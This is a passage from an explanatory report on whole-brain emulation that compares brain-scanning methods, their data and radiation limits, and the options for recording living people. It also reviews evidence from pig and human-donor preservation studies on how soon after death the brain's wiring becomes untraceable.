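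SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a whole human brain in this way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a brain would take about 2.3 years. The next version is meant to reach 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, which would cut the time to 69 days.

The project will map the distribution of cells and the long fibre pathways between regions. Despite its name, it isn't designed to show individual synapses. Its resolution is 300 nanometres, six times the width of the finest axons. Using 20-nanometre voxels would multiply their number by 3,375, so the scan would take about 7,700 years at the same number of voxels per second. Smaller voxels also need much more radiation, which would slow the scan further.

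Ptychography gets finer detail by moving an X-ray beam across the sample in overlapping steps. A computer reconstructs the image from how the tissue scatters the beam. Researchers have used it to image individual synapses, but it is still far too slow for a whole brain. The main physical limit is radiation, because the high doses required can damage even dead tissue. In theory, X-rays could resolve about 10 nanometres in frozen tissue.

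Because X-ray imaging usually leaves the tissue usable, a facility could combine it with other methods. It might X-ray each slab before slicing it, then use the large fibres and blood vessels in the images to realign the slabs. Another proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it, which might make synapses visible while keeping imaging fast.

### Barcoding the neurons

Protein barcodes such as PRISM's would make neurons easier to trace, but researchers would still need a microscope to read the barcodes. Viruses carry the genes for the barcode proteins into living neurons, and each neuron makes a random combination of the proteins. After the subject dies, researchers stain the brain tissue for these proteins, usually in several rounds.

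The combinations don't have to be unique. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 34 million possible barcodes, so about 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Most of those neurons would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million of the brain's neurons would have a synaptic connection to another neuron with the same barcode, and their positions would help to distinguish many of them. E11 Bio (2024) expects that light-sheet microscopes could read its barcodes in expanded tissue at about the same resolution and speed as electron microscopy, for a tenth of the cost.

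The main problem is getting the genes into enough neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an intravenous virus that reaches 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. The neurons then typically need days or weeks to make the proteins, and must send them along the full length of their axons. Some markers may be fainter at the far end, which would change the barcode detected there. An AI could try to treat people before scanning them, but with this virus at least 80 percent of the cells in each brain would have no barcode.

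The table compares how long each method would take to image one human brain with a single instrument. The figures exclude the time to prepare and slice the tissue.

| Method | Voxel size or resolution (nm) | Years with one instrument | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscope, as used for H01 | 4 × 4 × 33 | 1.05 million | Measured on about 1 mm³ |
| Multi-beam electron microscope at 200 million voxels a second | 10 | 190,000 | Best sustained speed |
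| The same microscope with larger voxels | 20 | 24,000 | Best sustained speed |
| Transmission electron microscope with beam steering | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 333,000 | Projected |
| Photoemission electron microscope at 2 billion voxels a second | 8 × 8 × 30 | 9,800 | Projected |
| LICONN | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 940,000 | Measured on 0.001 mm³ |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 11,363 | Hypothetical combination |
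| SYNAPSE X-ray imaging | 300 | 2.3 | Reported speed, too coarse for synapses |

### Moving and storing the images

Finishing a 10-nanometre scan in a year would take about 190,000 multi-beam microscopes working in parallel. At two bytes (16 bits) per voxel, together they would produce

1.2 × 10^21 voxels × 16 bits ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^14 bits per second,

or about 600 terabits a second. Each microscope would contribute only about 3 gigabits a second, which an ordinary data-centre connection can carry.

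Existing facilities handle this much data. Zanichelli and colleagues note that experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider can produce about 8,000 terabits a second, which filtering and compression in the detectors reduce to 400. Google has reported moving up to 13,000 terabits a second inside a data centre. A compression method that makes electron microscope images 128 times smaller would reduce the brain scan's data rate to about 5 terabits a second. A scan with 30 colours of molecular label would produce 18,000 terabits a second, more than the Google figure, but compression would reduce this to about 140.

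Storing the uncompressed images would be harder. The 2.4 zettabytes from a 10-nanometre scan would fill about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Collins and colleagues assume 18-nanometre voxels of one byte each, which comes to 206 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). Hard disks for that would cost about 2.3 billion dollars at 2023 prices. Compressing the images 128-fold as they came off the microscopes would cut the cost to about 18 million dollars.

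That compression method discards some detail. Its developers found that software could separate the neurons in the compressed images about as well as in the originals, but an emulation might depend on smaller features. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend that early scans keep enough raw data to show vesicles and other structures inside cells.

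## Could living people be recorded without harming them?

No existing instrument can map the synapses of a living human brain. MRI is harmless but far too coarse, and X-ray scans detailed enough to show the thinnest axons would deliver tens of thousands of times a lethal dose. Microscopic robots that read the brain from inside may be physically possible, but nobody has built anything close to them. An AI could instead imitate people from what they have said and written, but it would have to make up whatever they never expressed.

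### Magnetic resonance imaging

The Iseult scanner near Paris has a 132-ton magnet and a field of 11.7 tesla, about four times as strong as a good hospital scanner's. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) describes its first 20 volunteers, who each spent 90 minutes inside. Tests of balance, attention, blood pressure and chromosome damage showed no harm. The finest images took about five minutes and had voxels measuring 0.19 by 0.19 by 1 millimetre. Each voxel would contain about 5 million synapses at the density found in H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and even a cube 0.2 millimetres wide would contain more than a million.

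Smaller voxels give a weaker signal. MRI detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. The magnet makes slightly more of them point one way than the other, a radio pulse tips them over, and they give off a faint radio signal. At 1 tesla the surplus is only about one nucleus in 100,000. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* explains that the signal is detectable only because brain tissue contains so many of these nuclei.

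A voxel half as wide contains one-eighth as much water and gives one-eighth of the signal, while the noise stays about the same. Repeating a scan *n* times improves the signal-to-noise ratio only by the square root of *n*, so making up for that factor of eight takes 64 scans. Scanning time therefore rises with the sixth power of resolution. With the same equipment, a five-minute Iseult scan would take about ten years if its voxels were one-tenth as wide. Movement already spoiled about two-thirds of the high-resolution scans.

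Stronger magnets improve resolution, but slowly. Boulant and colleagues compared scans of equal length and similar contrast, and found that going from 3 to 11.7 tesla reduced voxel width from 0.5 to 0.2 millimetres. Obriot, Amor and colleagues note in *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (2026) that a 14-tesla scanner is in development. Following an axon would require voxels about 10 nanometres wide, and Iseult's finest voxels each have 36 trillion times the volume of one that size.

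The movement of water sets another limit. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculate how far a water molecule typically drifts during a measurement lasting a tenth of a second:

√(6 × 2,300 µm² per second × 0.1 seconds) ≈ 37 µm.

Water molecules drift during the measurement, which blurs anything much smaller than the distance they travel. A shorter measurement reduces the blur, but to keep the drift below 300 nanometres, roughly the width of a synapse, the measurement would have to finish within 7 microseconds. That leaves hardly any time to collect a signal from the small amount of water in a space that size.

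Researchers can get finer images of small dead samples. The smallest voxel that *Magnetic resonance microscopy for submillimeter samples in a horizontal MR scanner* lists for biological tissue is 4.7 micrometres wide, in chemically fixed rat brain. At H01's density, that voxel would still hold about 15 synapses. *Ultra-high resolution magnetic resonance microscopy of in situ gadolinium gold nanoparticle-labeled cells* gives 3 micrometres as the commonly accepted limit. Reaching it takes many repeated scans and detector coils too small to fit around a head.

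### Measuring activity from outside the head

Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. Obriot and colleagues used it to make the first whole-brain recordings at 11.7 tesla, in four people. Each voxel was 1.2 millimetres wide and would hold about 26,000 neurons at H01's density, and the scanner took one image every two seconds. The recordings showed which regions were active when the volunteers read, pressed buttons or did arithmetic. A better scanner could shrink the voxels, but the blood response takes a second or two and typically spreads over about a millimetre.

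Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside it. Both track changes in brain activity much faster than functional MRI does, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe their spatial resolution as even coarser. Each sensor detects the combined activity of large numbers of neurons, and many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same reading.

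Ultrasound at 100 megahertz can resolve features about 15 micrometres apart, roughly 50 times the width of a synapse. At that frequency, each centimetre of brain tissue weakens the sound by a factor of 100,000, and bone weakens it far more. Lower frequencies get through but show less detail. Visible light scatters within a fraction of a millimetre of brain tissue, and the best infrared methods reach only one or two millimetres, too shallow to get through the scalp and skull.

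### X-rays

X-rays pass through the head easily, and researchers have used them to show individual synapses in dead tissue. For a living person, the problem is the dose, which rises steeply as the features being imaged get smaller. Howells, Beetz and colleagues explain why in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage*.

Suppose the smallest feature to be detected is a cube of width *d*. Its contrast *C* with its surroundings is proportional to *d*, because the beam passes through less of a smaller cube. To stand out reliably from random variation in the number of X-ray photons, the feature needs *N* photons per unit area, where

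*N* × *d*² > 25 / *C*².

Since *C* is proportional to *d*, *N* must be proportional to 1/*d*⁴. Halving the feature size therefore multiplies the dose by 16. Most of the team's measurements on yeast cells fitted this rule, though some showed a less steep rise.

Radiation dose is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram. Howells and colleagues estimate that imaging protein in frozen samples at 10-nanometre detail takes about a billion grays, roughly the most such a sample can tolerate before that detail disappears. Egerton and Nave (2026), in *Damage-limited resolution for X-ray and electron microscopy of organic specimens*, give a similar estimate of 800 million grays for 8 nanometres. They put a lethal dose for a human at a few tens of grays, though several grays to the whole body can kill. The table applies the fourth-power rule to the billion-gray estimate.

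| Smallest feature | Dose needed (grays) | Compared with 30 grays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 1 billion | 33 million times |
| 50 nm | 1.6 million | 53,000 times |
| 100 nm | 100,000 | 3,300 times |
| 1,000 nm | 10 | One-third |

Boiling away a kilogram of water from body temperature takes about 2.5 million joules. The radiation dose needed for 50-nanometre detail would boil off most of the water in the brain, and the dose for 10-nanometre detail carries hundreds of times the energy needed to boil the brain dry. In practice the dose can be higher. Howells and colleagues used 20 million grays for a 50-nanometre image of freeze-dried yeast, though they deliberately overexposed the cells to look for damage.

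Better engineering can't do much about this, because the limit comes from the number of photons needed to tell a feature from noise. A perfect detector would help by only a modest factor. Heavy-metal stains greatly increase contrast, but the staining methods work on dead, fixed tissue. The estimates are also for small frozen samples, and a warm head some 15 centimetres thick would be harder to image.

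### Recording neurons from inside the brain

Electrodes can record individual neurons in living people, but surgeons have to insert them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. In one participant, some of the threads slipped out of place after surgery. Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, have so far been used mainly for short recordings in patients already undergoing brain surgery. One study isolated 596 neurons in eight patients, up to about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes.

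Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second without damaging the brain. They allowed the equipment to give off 40 milliwatts of heat, which would warm the brain by about 2 °C, and to take up 1 percent of the brain's volume. It would produce about 100 billion bits of data a second. They present all three figures as first approximations, and the volume limit in particular is a guess. For a human brain, the figures scale up to roughly 100 watts, 12 cubic centimetres and 86 trillion bits a second.

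An electrode can't distinguish a neuron's signal from noise beyond about 130 micrometres. About 800 neurons fit within that distance in mouse cortex, but their signals overlap. When Marblestone and colleagues wrote, software could separate about 10 neurons per electrode, and they estimated a practical limit of about 100. Recording a whole human brain would therefore take between 860 million and 8.6 billion electrodes. Wires averaging 5 centimetres long would have to be less than about 190 nanometres thick for 8.6 billion of them to fit within the volume limit. Chip factories can make structures that thin, but it is much harder to thread billions of them through a brain without cutting its blood vessels.

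Wireless sensors would avoid the wires but produce more heat. In a mouse, just amplifying the neurons' signals would give off about 500 milliwatts, 12 times the limit. The heat is mostly an engineering problem, since the electronics of 2013 used more than a million times as much energy per bit as thermodynamics requires. Getting the data out by radio is a more basic problem, because radio waves that penetrate tissue well are so long that many transmitters inside one brain would interfere with each other. Marblestone and colleagues think infrared light or ultrasound could work instead.

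Another proposal is to have neurons record their own activity. An engineered enzyme would copy DNA inside each cell and make more mistakes when the neuron was active, so the pattern of mistakes would show when it had fired. This would need very little power or space. However, the genes for the enzyme would have to be delivered to every neuron, and reading the DNA afterwards would normally mean taking the brain apart.

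If an AI could record every neuron, it might infer some connections from timing. When one neuron regularly fires a few thousandths of a second before another, it may be driving the other. But a third neuron that drives both would produce the same pattern. In some brain areas, up to 90 percent of certain kinds of neuron fire less than once in ten seconds, so their connections would rarely show up. A memory the person didn't recall during the recording might leave almost no sign in it.

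Stimulating neurons and watching which others respond would give stronger evidence, as Randi and colleagues showed in worms. At one neuron per second, stimulating every neuron in a human brain would take 2,700 years. Stimulating many at once would be faster, but it would be harder to tell which neuron caused which response. The person would also experience the stimulation, and it could change the synapses being measured. Recordings of living people are more useful as a supplement to a later destructive scan.

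### Robots in the blood vessels

In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested sending billions of microscopic robots through the brain's capillaries to scan it from inside. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later worked with Nuno Martins and colleagues on a more detailed proposal, in which robots would leave the blood vessels and settle inside glia, next to synapses and at the points where axons begin. In 2019 they estimated that the robots would transmit about 6 × 10^16 bits a second, through optical fibres that other robots would install.

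Capillaries come close to every neuron. Marblestone and colleagues give their average spacing as about 73 micrometres and their average width as 8 micrometres, roughly the size of a red blood cell. But a robot that stayed in a capillary would have the same trouble as any other instrument. Its voltage readings could mix signals from hundreds of neurons, and ordinary light would not resolve a 50-nanometre axon even a few micrometres away. To map the wiring, robots would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed layer of cells lining the vessels.

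Placing one robot at every synapse would take about 1.7 × 10^14 robots. To fit within 1 percent of the brain's volume, each could be only about 400 nanometres wide, smaller than most bacteria. A more plausible design might use 10 billion robots the size of cells, each visiting 17,000 synapses. At ten seconds per synapse, they would finish in about two days. But the gaps between brain cells are only tens of nanometres wide, so the robots would have to reach through them with extremely thin probes or push the tissue apart as they moved.

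Robots could burn glucose, as the brain does. The brain runs on about 15 watts, so if 10 billion robots together took up to a tenth of that, each would have at most 0.15 billionths of a watt. A commercial radio tag uses more than 60,000 times as much. With ordinary circuits, which use about 10^-15 joules per bit, each robot could perform 150,000 simple operations a second. At the efficiency that Marblestone and colleagues consider physically realistic, it could perform nearly a billion. Physics therefore allows for a fairly capable robot, though movement would use some of the energy.

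Getting the data out may be easier than Freitas's figure implies. His robots would transmit the brain's activity as it happens, but its wiring stays in place long enough to be read slowly. A 2-petabyte record of the connections, with their strengths and positions, could be sent out in a week at about 26 billion bits a second. Infrared light could in principle carry more than that through a few millimetres of tissue, and robots deeper in the brain could relay data through their neighbours. But each robot would have to recognise synapses and trace axons on the spot, because sending out raw images at 10-nanometre resolution in the same week would take about a million times as much capacity.

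Engineers have demonstrated only a few of the capabilities this would require. By 2013 they had made working radio tags 50 micrometres wide, still too big for a capillary. Biologists knew by then that some immune cells can swallow objects 20 micrometres across and that others can cross the blood-brain barrier. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported attaching cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells, which carried them from a mouse's bloodstream to an inflamed part of its brain. The devices, powered by light from outside, then stimulated nearby neurons. Nobody has shown a device that can find its own way between neurons, identify a synapse and report which two cells the synapse joins. Nobody has tested whether a brain would tolerate billions of such devices, and blocking too many capillaries would cause a stroke.

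### Rebuilding a person from what they said and did

The least invasive option is to leave the brain alone and model the person from data. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, describes a hypothetical model trained first on humans in general and then on one individual's data, perhaps petabytes of it. In the terms used earlier, this would be a simulation, not an emulation. The technical question is how much of a person it could recover.

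The diary that Zanichelli and colleagues use as their example contains far too little information to specify a brain, and even a complete transcript of everything a person ever said would be tiny compared with their connectome. Someone who spoke 16,000 words a day for 80 years would produce about 470 million words. At ten bits per word, roughly what good compression achieves, the transcript would take up 0.6 gigabytes, less than a millionth of the petabyte or so in the connectome. Video would take up far more storage, but much of it would record the person's surroundings.

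The best reply is that the AI would already know a great deal about how people think, and would need only enough data to work out how a particular person differs from others. If a thousand possibilities remain for some detail, ten bits are enough to settle it. If everything else about the person makes one possibility nearly certain, the detail takes almost no bits. Someone's politics, sense of humour and first language affect so much of what they say that a modest sample of it may reveal all three.

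This works only for details that left some trace. A man may never have told anyone the name of his childhood imaginary friend. A good model of human childhood might narrow it to a thousand names, but his messages wouldn't contain the ten bits of information needed to pick the right one. However intelligent the AI is, it can't tell apart two people whose different memories would have produced the same record. It could fill some of the gaps by interviewing living people, but they conceal things, forget to mention others, and can't put much of what they know into words.

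In the largest early test of the idea, in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview about 1,000 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answers about 81 percent of the time. The models matched the participants' answers about 69 percent of the time, which is 85 percent of the rate at which participants matched themselves. Models given only basic demographic facts reached 71 percent of that rate, so most of the success came from knowing what people of a certain age, sex and background tend to say.

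Later results were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on "digital twins" built from people's answers to some 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers with about 75 percent accuracy, but generic profiles based on demographics did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was only about 0.2, though detailed personal data improved it. Better models will presumably raise these scores. Neither project tested private memories, and multiple-choice questions about opinions reveal little about them.

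A record of this kind could preserve a person's opinions, their way of talking and the stories they often told. It would lose most of what they kept to themselves, along with skills that no camera captured, and its users would have trouble telling real memories from invented ones. The quality would also vary greatly from person to person. Someone who has spent 20 years online leaves plenty of material, but the record of a baby, or of an old farmer who never owned a phone, would describe little more than an average person of their age and region.

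## How soon after death is the information lost?

Nobody knows when a dead brain stops containing enough information to specify the person. Researchers know more about when the brain becomes hard to preserve. At body temperature, preservative begins failing to reach parts of the brain within about 5 to 10 minutes of the heart stopping. In pigs, the time limit for preserving a brain well enough to trace each synapse back to the neurons it joins seems to lie between 14 and 18 minutes. Some structures last a day or more, and the main dispute is over how much of the original wiring a future scanner could reconstruct from them.

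### From seconds to days

Electrical activity and consciousness stop within seconds of the brain losing blood flow, because it holds very little oxygen. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues explain in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (2019) that glucose and ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, run out within minutes. The lack of energy does the harm rather than the electrical silence, since surgical patients whose circulation stops while they are cold generally wake with their memories. Neurons constantly pump charged atoms across their membranes, and when the pumps stop, the membranes lose their voltage and the transmitter glutamate builds up to toxic levels.

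Water then moves into the cells. *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the fluid surrounding the brain began to enter the tissue two to three minutes after circulation stopped and flowed fastest at around seven minutes. Much of the water ends up in astrocytes, glia that wrap around the blood vessels.

Over the following hours, the cells' own enzymes digest them from the inside. Vrselja and colleagues compared pig brains one hour and ten hours after death. At one hour, neurons in the hippocampus were swollen, and an electron microscope already showed empty bubbles and broken membranes. After ten hours at room temperature, many neurons had shrivelled or fallen apart. But some tougher structures were still recognisable, including myelin (the insulation around larger axons) and the dense plate of protein on the receiving side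 of a synapse.

Cold slows all of this. *Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, uses the rule that every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, decay at 0 °C is about 13 times slower than at 37 °C, so a day at 0 °C would do roughly as much damage as two hours at body temperature. Cooling works best when it starts before the heart stops. A brain that is already at 18 °C at that point uses energy so slowly that its stores last longer and swelling starts later. A brain that starts warm takes hours to cool inside the head, and much of the damage happens in that time. Anatomists already knew about the effect of temperature in the eighteenth century, when William Hunter advised them to inject preservative within 8 hours of death in summer and 24 in winter.

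### When preservative can't get in

Fixative soaks in from the surface too slowly to save the middle of a whole human brain, so researchers pump it through the blood vessels. They must do this before the vessels close, which is a separate deadline from the decay of the tissue. A region still in fair condition when its vessels close may then decay because no fixative reaches it. The failure to restore flow through the small vessels is called "no-reflow".

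*Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (McKenzie, de Wolf et al., 2026) describes four causes of poor flow through the brain's blood vessels. Red blood cells clump together, and after a slow death true clots form as well. Swollen astrocytes squeeze the capillaries from outside. The muscle cells around small vessels tighten and may then lock, much as limbs stiffen in rigor mortis. Finally, the vessel walls break down and fluid leaks into the tissue. In one mouse study, the rings of muscle at the entrances to capillaries narrowed from about 5 micrometres to 4 within minutes, and to 1.5 over the next 25 minutes. A tube's resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its diameter, so the resistance at those entrances would increase more than a hundredfold.

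*How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of how well fluid reaches the brain after its circulation has stopped. The table combines three of the animal experiments it describes. The last column shows what was still blocked after the animals' own hearts had been circulating blood again for half an hour.

| Minutes without blood flow | Rabbit brain not filled by ink | Pressure needed to fill a rabbit brain (mmHg) | Cat forebrain without flow during resuscitation | Cat forebrain without flow 30 minutes later |
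|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Little or none | 22 (filled 95%) | 21% | 7% |
| 15 | About half | Over 70 | 42% | 30% |
| 30 | About 60% | Over 103 | 70% | 65% |

Results vary much more between studies. After 15 minutes, the ink reached from 5 to 90 percent of the brain, while some studies that used blood found flow nearly everywhere after 30 or even 60 minutes. Kalfus and colleagues attribute most of this variation to method. Ink particles can clog vessels even in healthy animals, and the blood studies often used coarser measurements. They found no sharp deadline that held across experiments, and no replicated method that reliably fills nearly all of the brain in nearly every animal after a delay of any length.

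Two treatments can extend the deadline, but both have to start while the subject is alive. Rabbits given concentrated glucose before their blood flow was stopped for 15 minutes had blockages in 1.5 percent of the brain, compared with 51 percent in untreated rabbits. Piglets cooled to 18 °C beforehand had measurable flow in every brain region after an hour without blood flow. This roughly fits the halving rule, which would extend a 14-minute limit to about 52 minutes at that temperature, although the measurement couldn't show whether every capillary was open.

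Blockages can also clear if blood flow returns. In another rabbit experiment, the unfilled area fell from 44 percent to 5 percent after two hours of normal circulation. This clearing helps patients but is less useful for preservation, because the blocked regions keep decaying until they clear.

### Nectome's pigs

Aurelia Song, LaVergne and Wróbel, a team associated with the preservation company Nectome, used pigs to test how soon after death preservation must begin. Their 2026 preprint, whose abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, describes adapting an earlier laboratory method for use after physician-assisted death. In the laboratory, the pump could take over from a heart that was still beating, but assisted-dying laws don't allow preservation to start until the patient is legally dead.

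The team stopped each pig's heart, waited, connected a pump to the circulation and washed out the blood. They then pumped in fixative, followed by antifreeze for cold storage. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Aurelia Song (2026) reports completing the surgery in 4 minutes 30 seconds. The team examined samples with light microscopes and with electron microscopes that produce three-dimensional images. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports that the successful samples had well-preserved membranes, intact mitochondria, clear synapses, and neuron branches that the team could follow from image to image.

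News reports and Nectome's own writing give the deadline for starting preservation as either 12 or 14 minutes. The preprint's figure of about 14 minutes comes from pigs. The 12-minute figure comes from earlier rat experiments, in which starting within that time gave what Song and Dever called "textbook-quality" preservation, while longer delays left some stretches of blood vessel unfilled. Song still uses 12 minutes as the working limit for larger animals and people, which is a sensible safety margin.

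The 14-minute estimate is based on three pigs. Kalfus and colleagues report that preservation succeeded in one after 13.8 minutes and failed in the other two after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The limit for those animals could therefore be anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, and one success isn't enough to tell how often the method would work after 13.8 minutes. Nobody has measured the equivalent limit in people.

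The preprint describes the successful brains as "connectomically traceable". This is the team's own judgement, based on samples, since nobody can yet image a whole pig brain in such detail. Song writes more cautiously that the results "appear traceable". One of the published images is credited to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation. Kalfus's review, which Wróbel co-wrote, notes that parts of the pigs' white matter were less well preserved, especially in the zones farthest from the main arteries. White matter carries the long axons between regions, so a poorly preserved patch could interrupt connections between two well-preserved areas.

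Song also demonstrated the method on a rat in front of Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, starting five minutes after the animal's heart stopped. Critch chose slices at random, had a laboratory at Berkeley image them, and consulted several neuroscientists before judging the brain traceable. Nectome then received a $550,000 investment on Critch's recommendation.

### Human brains after longer delays

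The best human result Song has published came from a 46-year-old man with ALS who died with medical assistance. Song began pumping preservative about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions of the brain received none. Even in a well-filled region, fluid had collected around the capillaries and the tissue between cell bodies looked indistinct. Hayworth reviewed the images and did not think neurons could be traced in them. Song reports the same outcome for every other human brain that Nectome preserved after an appreciable delay.

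Nectome sells preservation, and Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) describes its plan to offer the procedure to terminally ill people in Oregon. The company therefore has a commercial interest in this question, because a short deadline makes its carefully timed service look necessary. But Song originally hoped for a two-hour window, which would have allowed the company to work with ordinary hospices, and gave up that plan after seeing the damage.

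Much of the evidence that the information survives longer delays comes from Apex Neuroscience, a brain bank in Oregon that receives donors hours or days after death. Its researchers have the opposite stake in the answer. Kalfus and colleagues, who come from both organisations, acknowledge that their employers offer preservation services and disagree about the likely deadline.

In the 2025 perfusion study, Garrood and colleagues pumped formaldehyde solution into the brains of 77 donors and graded the results by eye, CT scan and microscope. The delay after death averaged about 37 hours, and longer delays gave worse results. Quality also differed between regions of the same brain. A few brains still scored moderately well by eye in at least some regions after six to eight days. Those scores show that fluid could still get in, but they don't show that synapses had survived.

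Other brain-bank studies looked at the tissue itself:

| Study | Treatment of the brain | What survived | What had deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* | Soaked in fixative up to 27 hours after death | Researchers could trace myelinated axons accurately between images | The method works best near the surface |
| *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* | Ten donated brains | Cell outlines under a light microscope; in some samples, synapses traceable across slices | Ambiguous zones between cells under an electron microscope |
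| *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* | Refrigerated within 6 hours, removed at 20 hours | Recognisable synapses and vesicles | Extensive bubbles throughout the tissue |
| *Honey, I shrunk the brain* | Two days of low oxygen before death, then 3 hours in the cold | Recognisable synapses and some intact-looking membranes | Severe shrinkage from the antifreeze |

The 27-hour result in *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* (Garrood, Thorn and colleagues, 2025) is easy to overrate because it concerns myelinated axons, the thickest and best-protected fibres in the brain. Most local connections run through much thinner, bare axons. A scan must reveal both the synapses and which neurons they belonged to. *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing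 this, because it followed some synapses through consecutive slices. The two case reports, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* and *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, show only that synapses were still visible.

### Restarting cells four hours after death

Vrselja and colleagues collected pig brains from a slaughterhouse and connected them to a pump four hours after death. For six hours, at body temperature, the pump delivered an oxygen-carrying fluid without blood cells, along with drugs to protect the tissue. Fluid reached the capillaries again. The blood vessels widened in response to a drug, the tissue consumed energy, and some synapses were spontaneously active. The team detected no coordinated electrical activity across the brain. Brains that received an ordinary control fluid swelled badly and lost all flow by the end.

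This is consistent with a 14-minute deadline because the two teams had different standards for success. The fluid was designed to help vessels and cells recover, and Vrselja and colleagues judged success by circulation and cell function, while Nectome needed every region to stay intact enough for tracing. Under the electron microscope, Vrselja and colleagues found broken membranes in all their groups, including the brains they had restarted.

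A neuron can stay alive after losing its connections. If the thin branches of its axon have broken, the cell body may keep consuming oxygen and making proteins without any record of which neurons it used to contact. Spontaneous activity at a synapse shows that the synapse works, but not that its strength is unchanged or that the rest of the circuit is intact. A restarted brain could therefore be useless for a scan. Fixation ends all metabolism but holds the wiring in place, so a fixed brain could be ideal for a scan even though none of its cells are alive.

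Irzyk (2026), in *This Week In Science*, reports that Bexorg, a company that grew out of the Yale research, now pumps oxygenated fluid through donated human brains. The brains show minimal coordinated neural firing, and the company keeps them under anaesthetic to reduce it further.

### Does untraceable mean unrecoverable?

Song and Hayworth want preservation to meet a strict standard, which is that the brain's wiring can be traced in images. Hayworth thinks a traceable brain very likely contains what is needed to restore the person, and Song agrees. Song argues that most of the ways a brain can become untraceable also destroy its structure, so we should assume the wiring is lost unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a sensible rule for a company selling preservation, because its customers can't complain if the preservation fails. But it is a rule about the burden of proof, so it is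 less conclusive about whether the information is actually lost. An image that today's experts can't trace may still contain enough information to determine the original wiring.

Damaged tissue may hold more information than it seems to. Garrood and colleagues found that light microscopes showed cell outlines and the paths of branches over micrometres in brains whose electron microscope images were ambiguous. A scan that combined several stains might fill some of the gaps. The protein plates at synapses also outlast many membranes, so a decayed brain may still show where its synapses were and roughly how large they were, even if the axons leading to them are hard to follow.

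Brains can also recover some function after delays that ruin preservation. Vrselja and colleagues cite experiments in which the brains of cats and macaques recovered electrical activity after an hour without blood. Those brains probably did not lose most of their wiring in the first 20 minutes. Preservation may therefore have failed in Nectome's later pigs more because fixative didn't reach the tissue than because the information was already gone. If so, a faster way of getting fixative into the tissue could preserve the brains of people whose blood vessels had already closed.

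But inference works only if enough evidence survives. Suppose ten axons enter a decayed patch and ten leave it. They can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying the right pairing takes about 22 bits of information. Differences in thickness, direction or surface proteins might supply those bits. If the axons look alike and nothing in the patch links them, even a superintelligence can only guess the pairing.

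The kind of damage therefore matters. Swelling bends and stretches structures without necessarily disconnecting them, so software might be able to reconstruct their original shape. Once membranes have dissolved and their contents have mixed, many different circuits could have left the same remains, so the brain fails the injectivity test that McIntyre proposed for preservation. A brain could also lose some connections without losing the person, particularly if each memory is spread across many synapses, but nobody knows how many connections it could lose.

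Researchers could test how soon the information is lost using mice whose neurons carry protein barcodes such as PRISM's. They would leave the brains at different temperatures for anywhere from no time to several days, then fix them all by the same method. One team would use the barcodes to identify which fragments belonged to the same neuron. A second team, without access to the barcodes, would reconstruct the wiring from the damaged structure. The barcode proteins might also leak or decay, so the first team would have to discard places where the barcodes had become unreliable.

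If the second team did no better than a model based only on general information about mouse brains, that method could not recover an individual mouse's wiring. High accuracy in tissue that experts had called untraceable would show that the strict standard was too strict. To find out whether the surviving connections were enough for a memory, the researchers would also have to run the blind test of what each mouse had learned.

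## Could brains be preserved first and scanned later?

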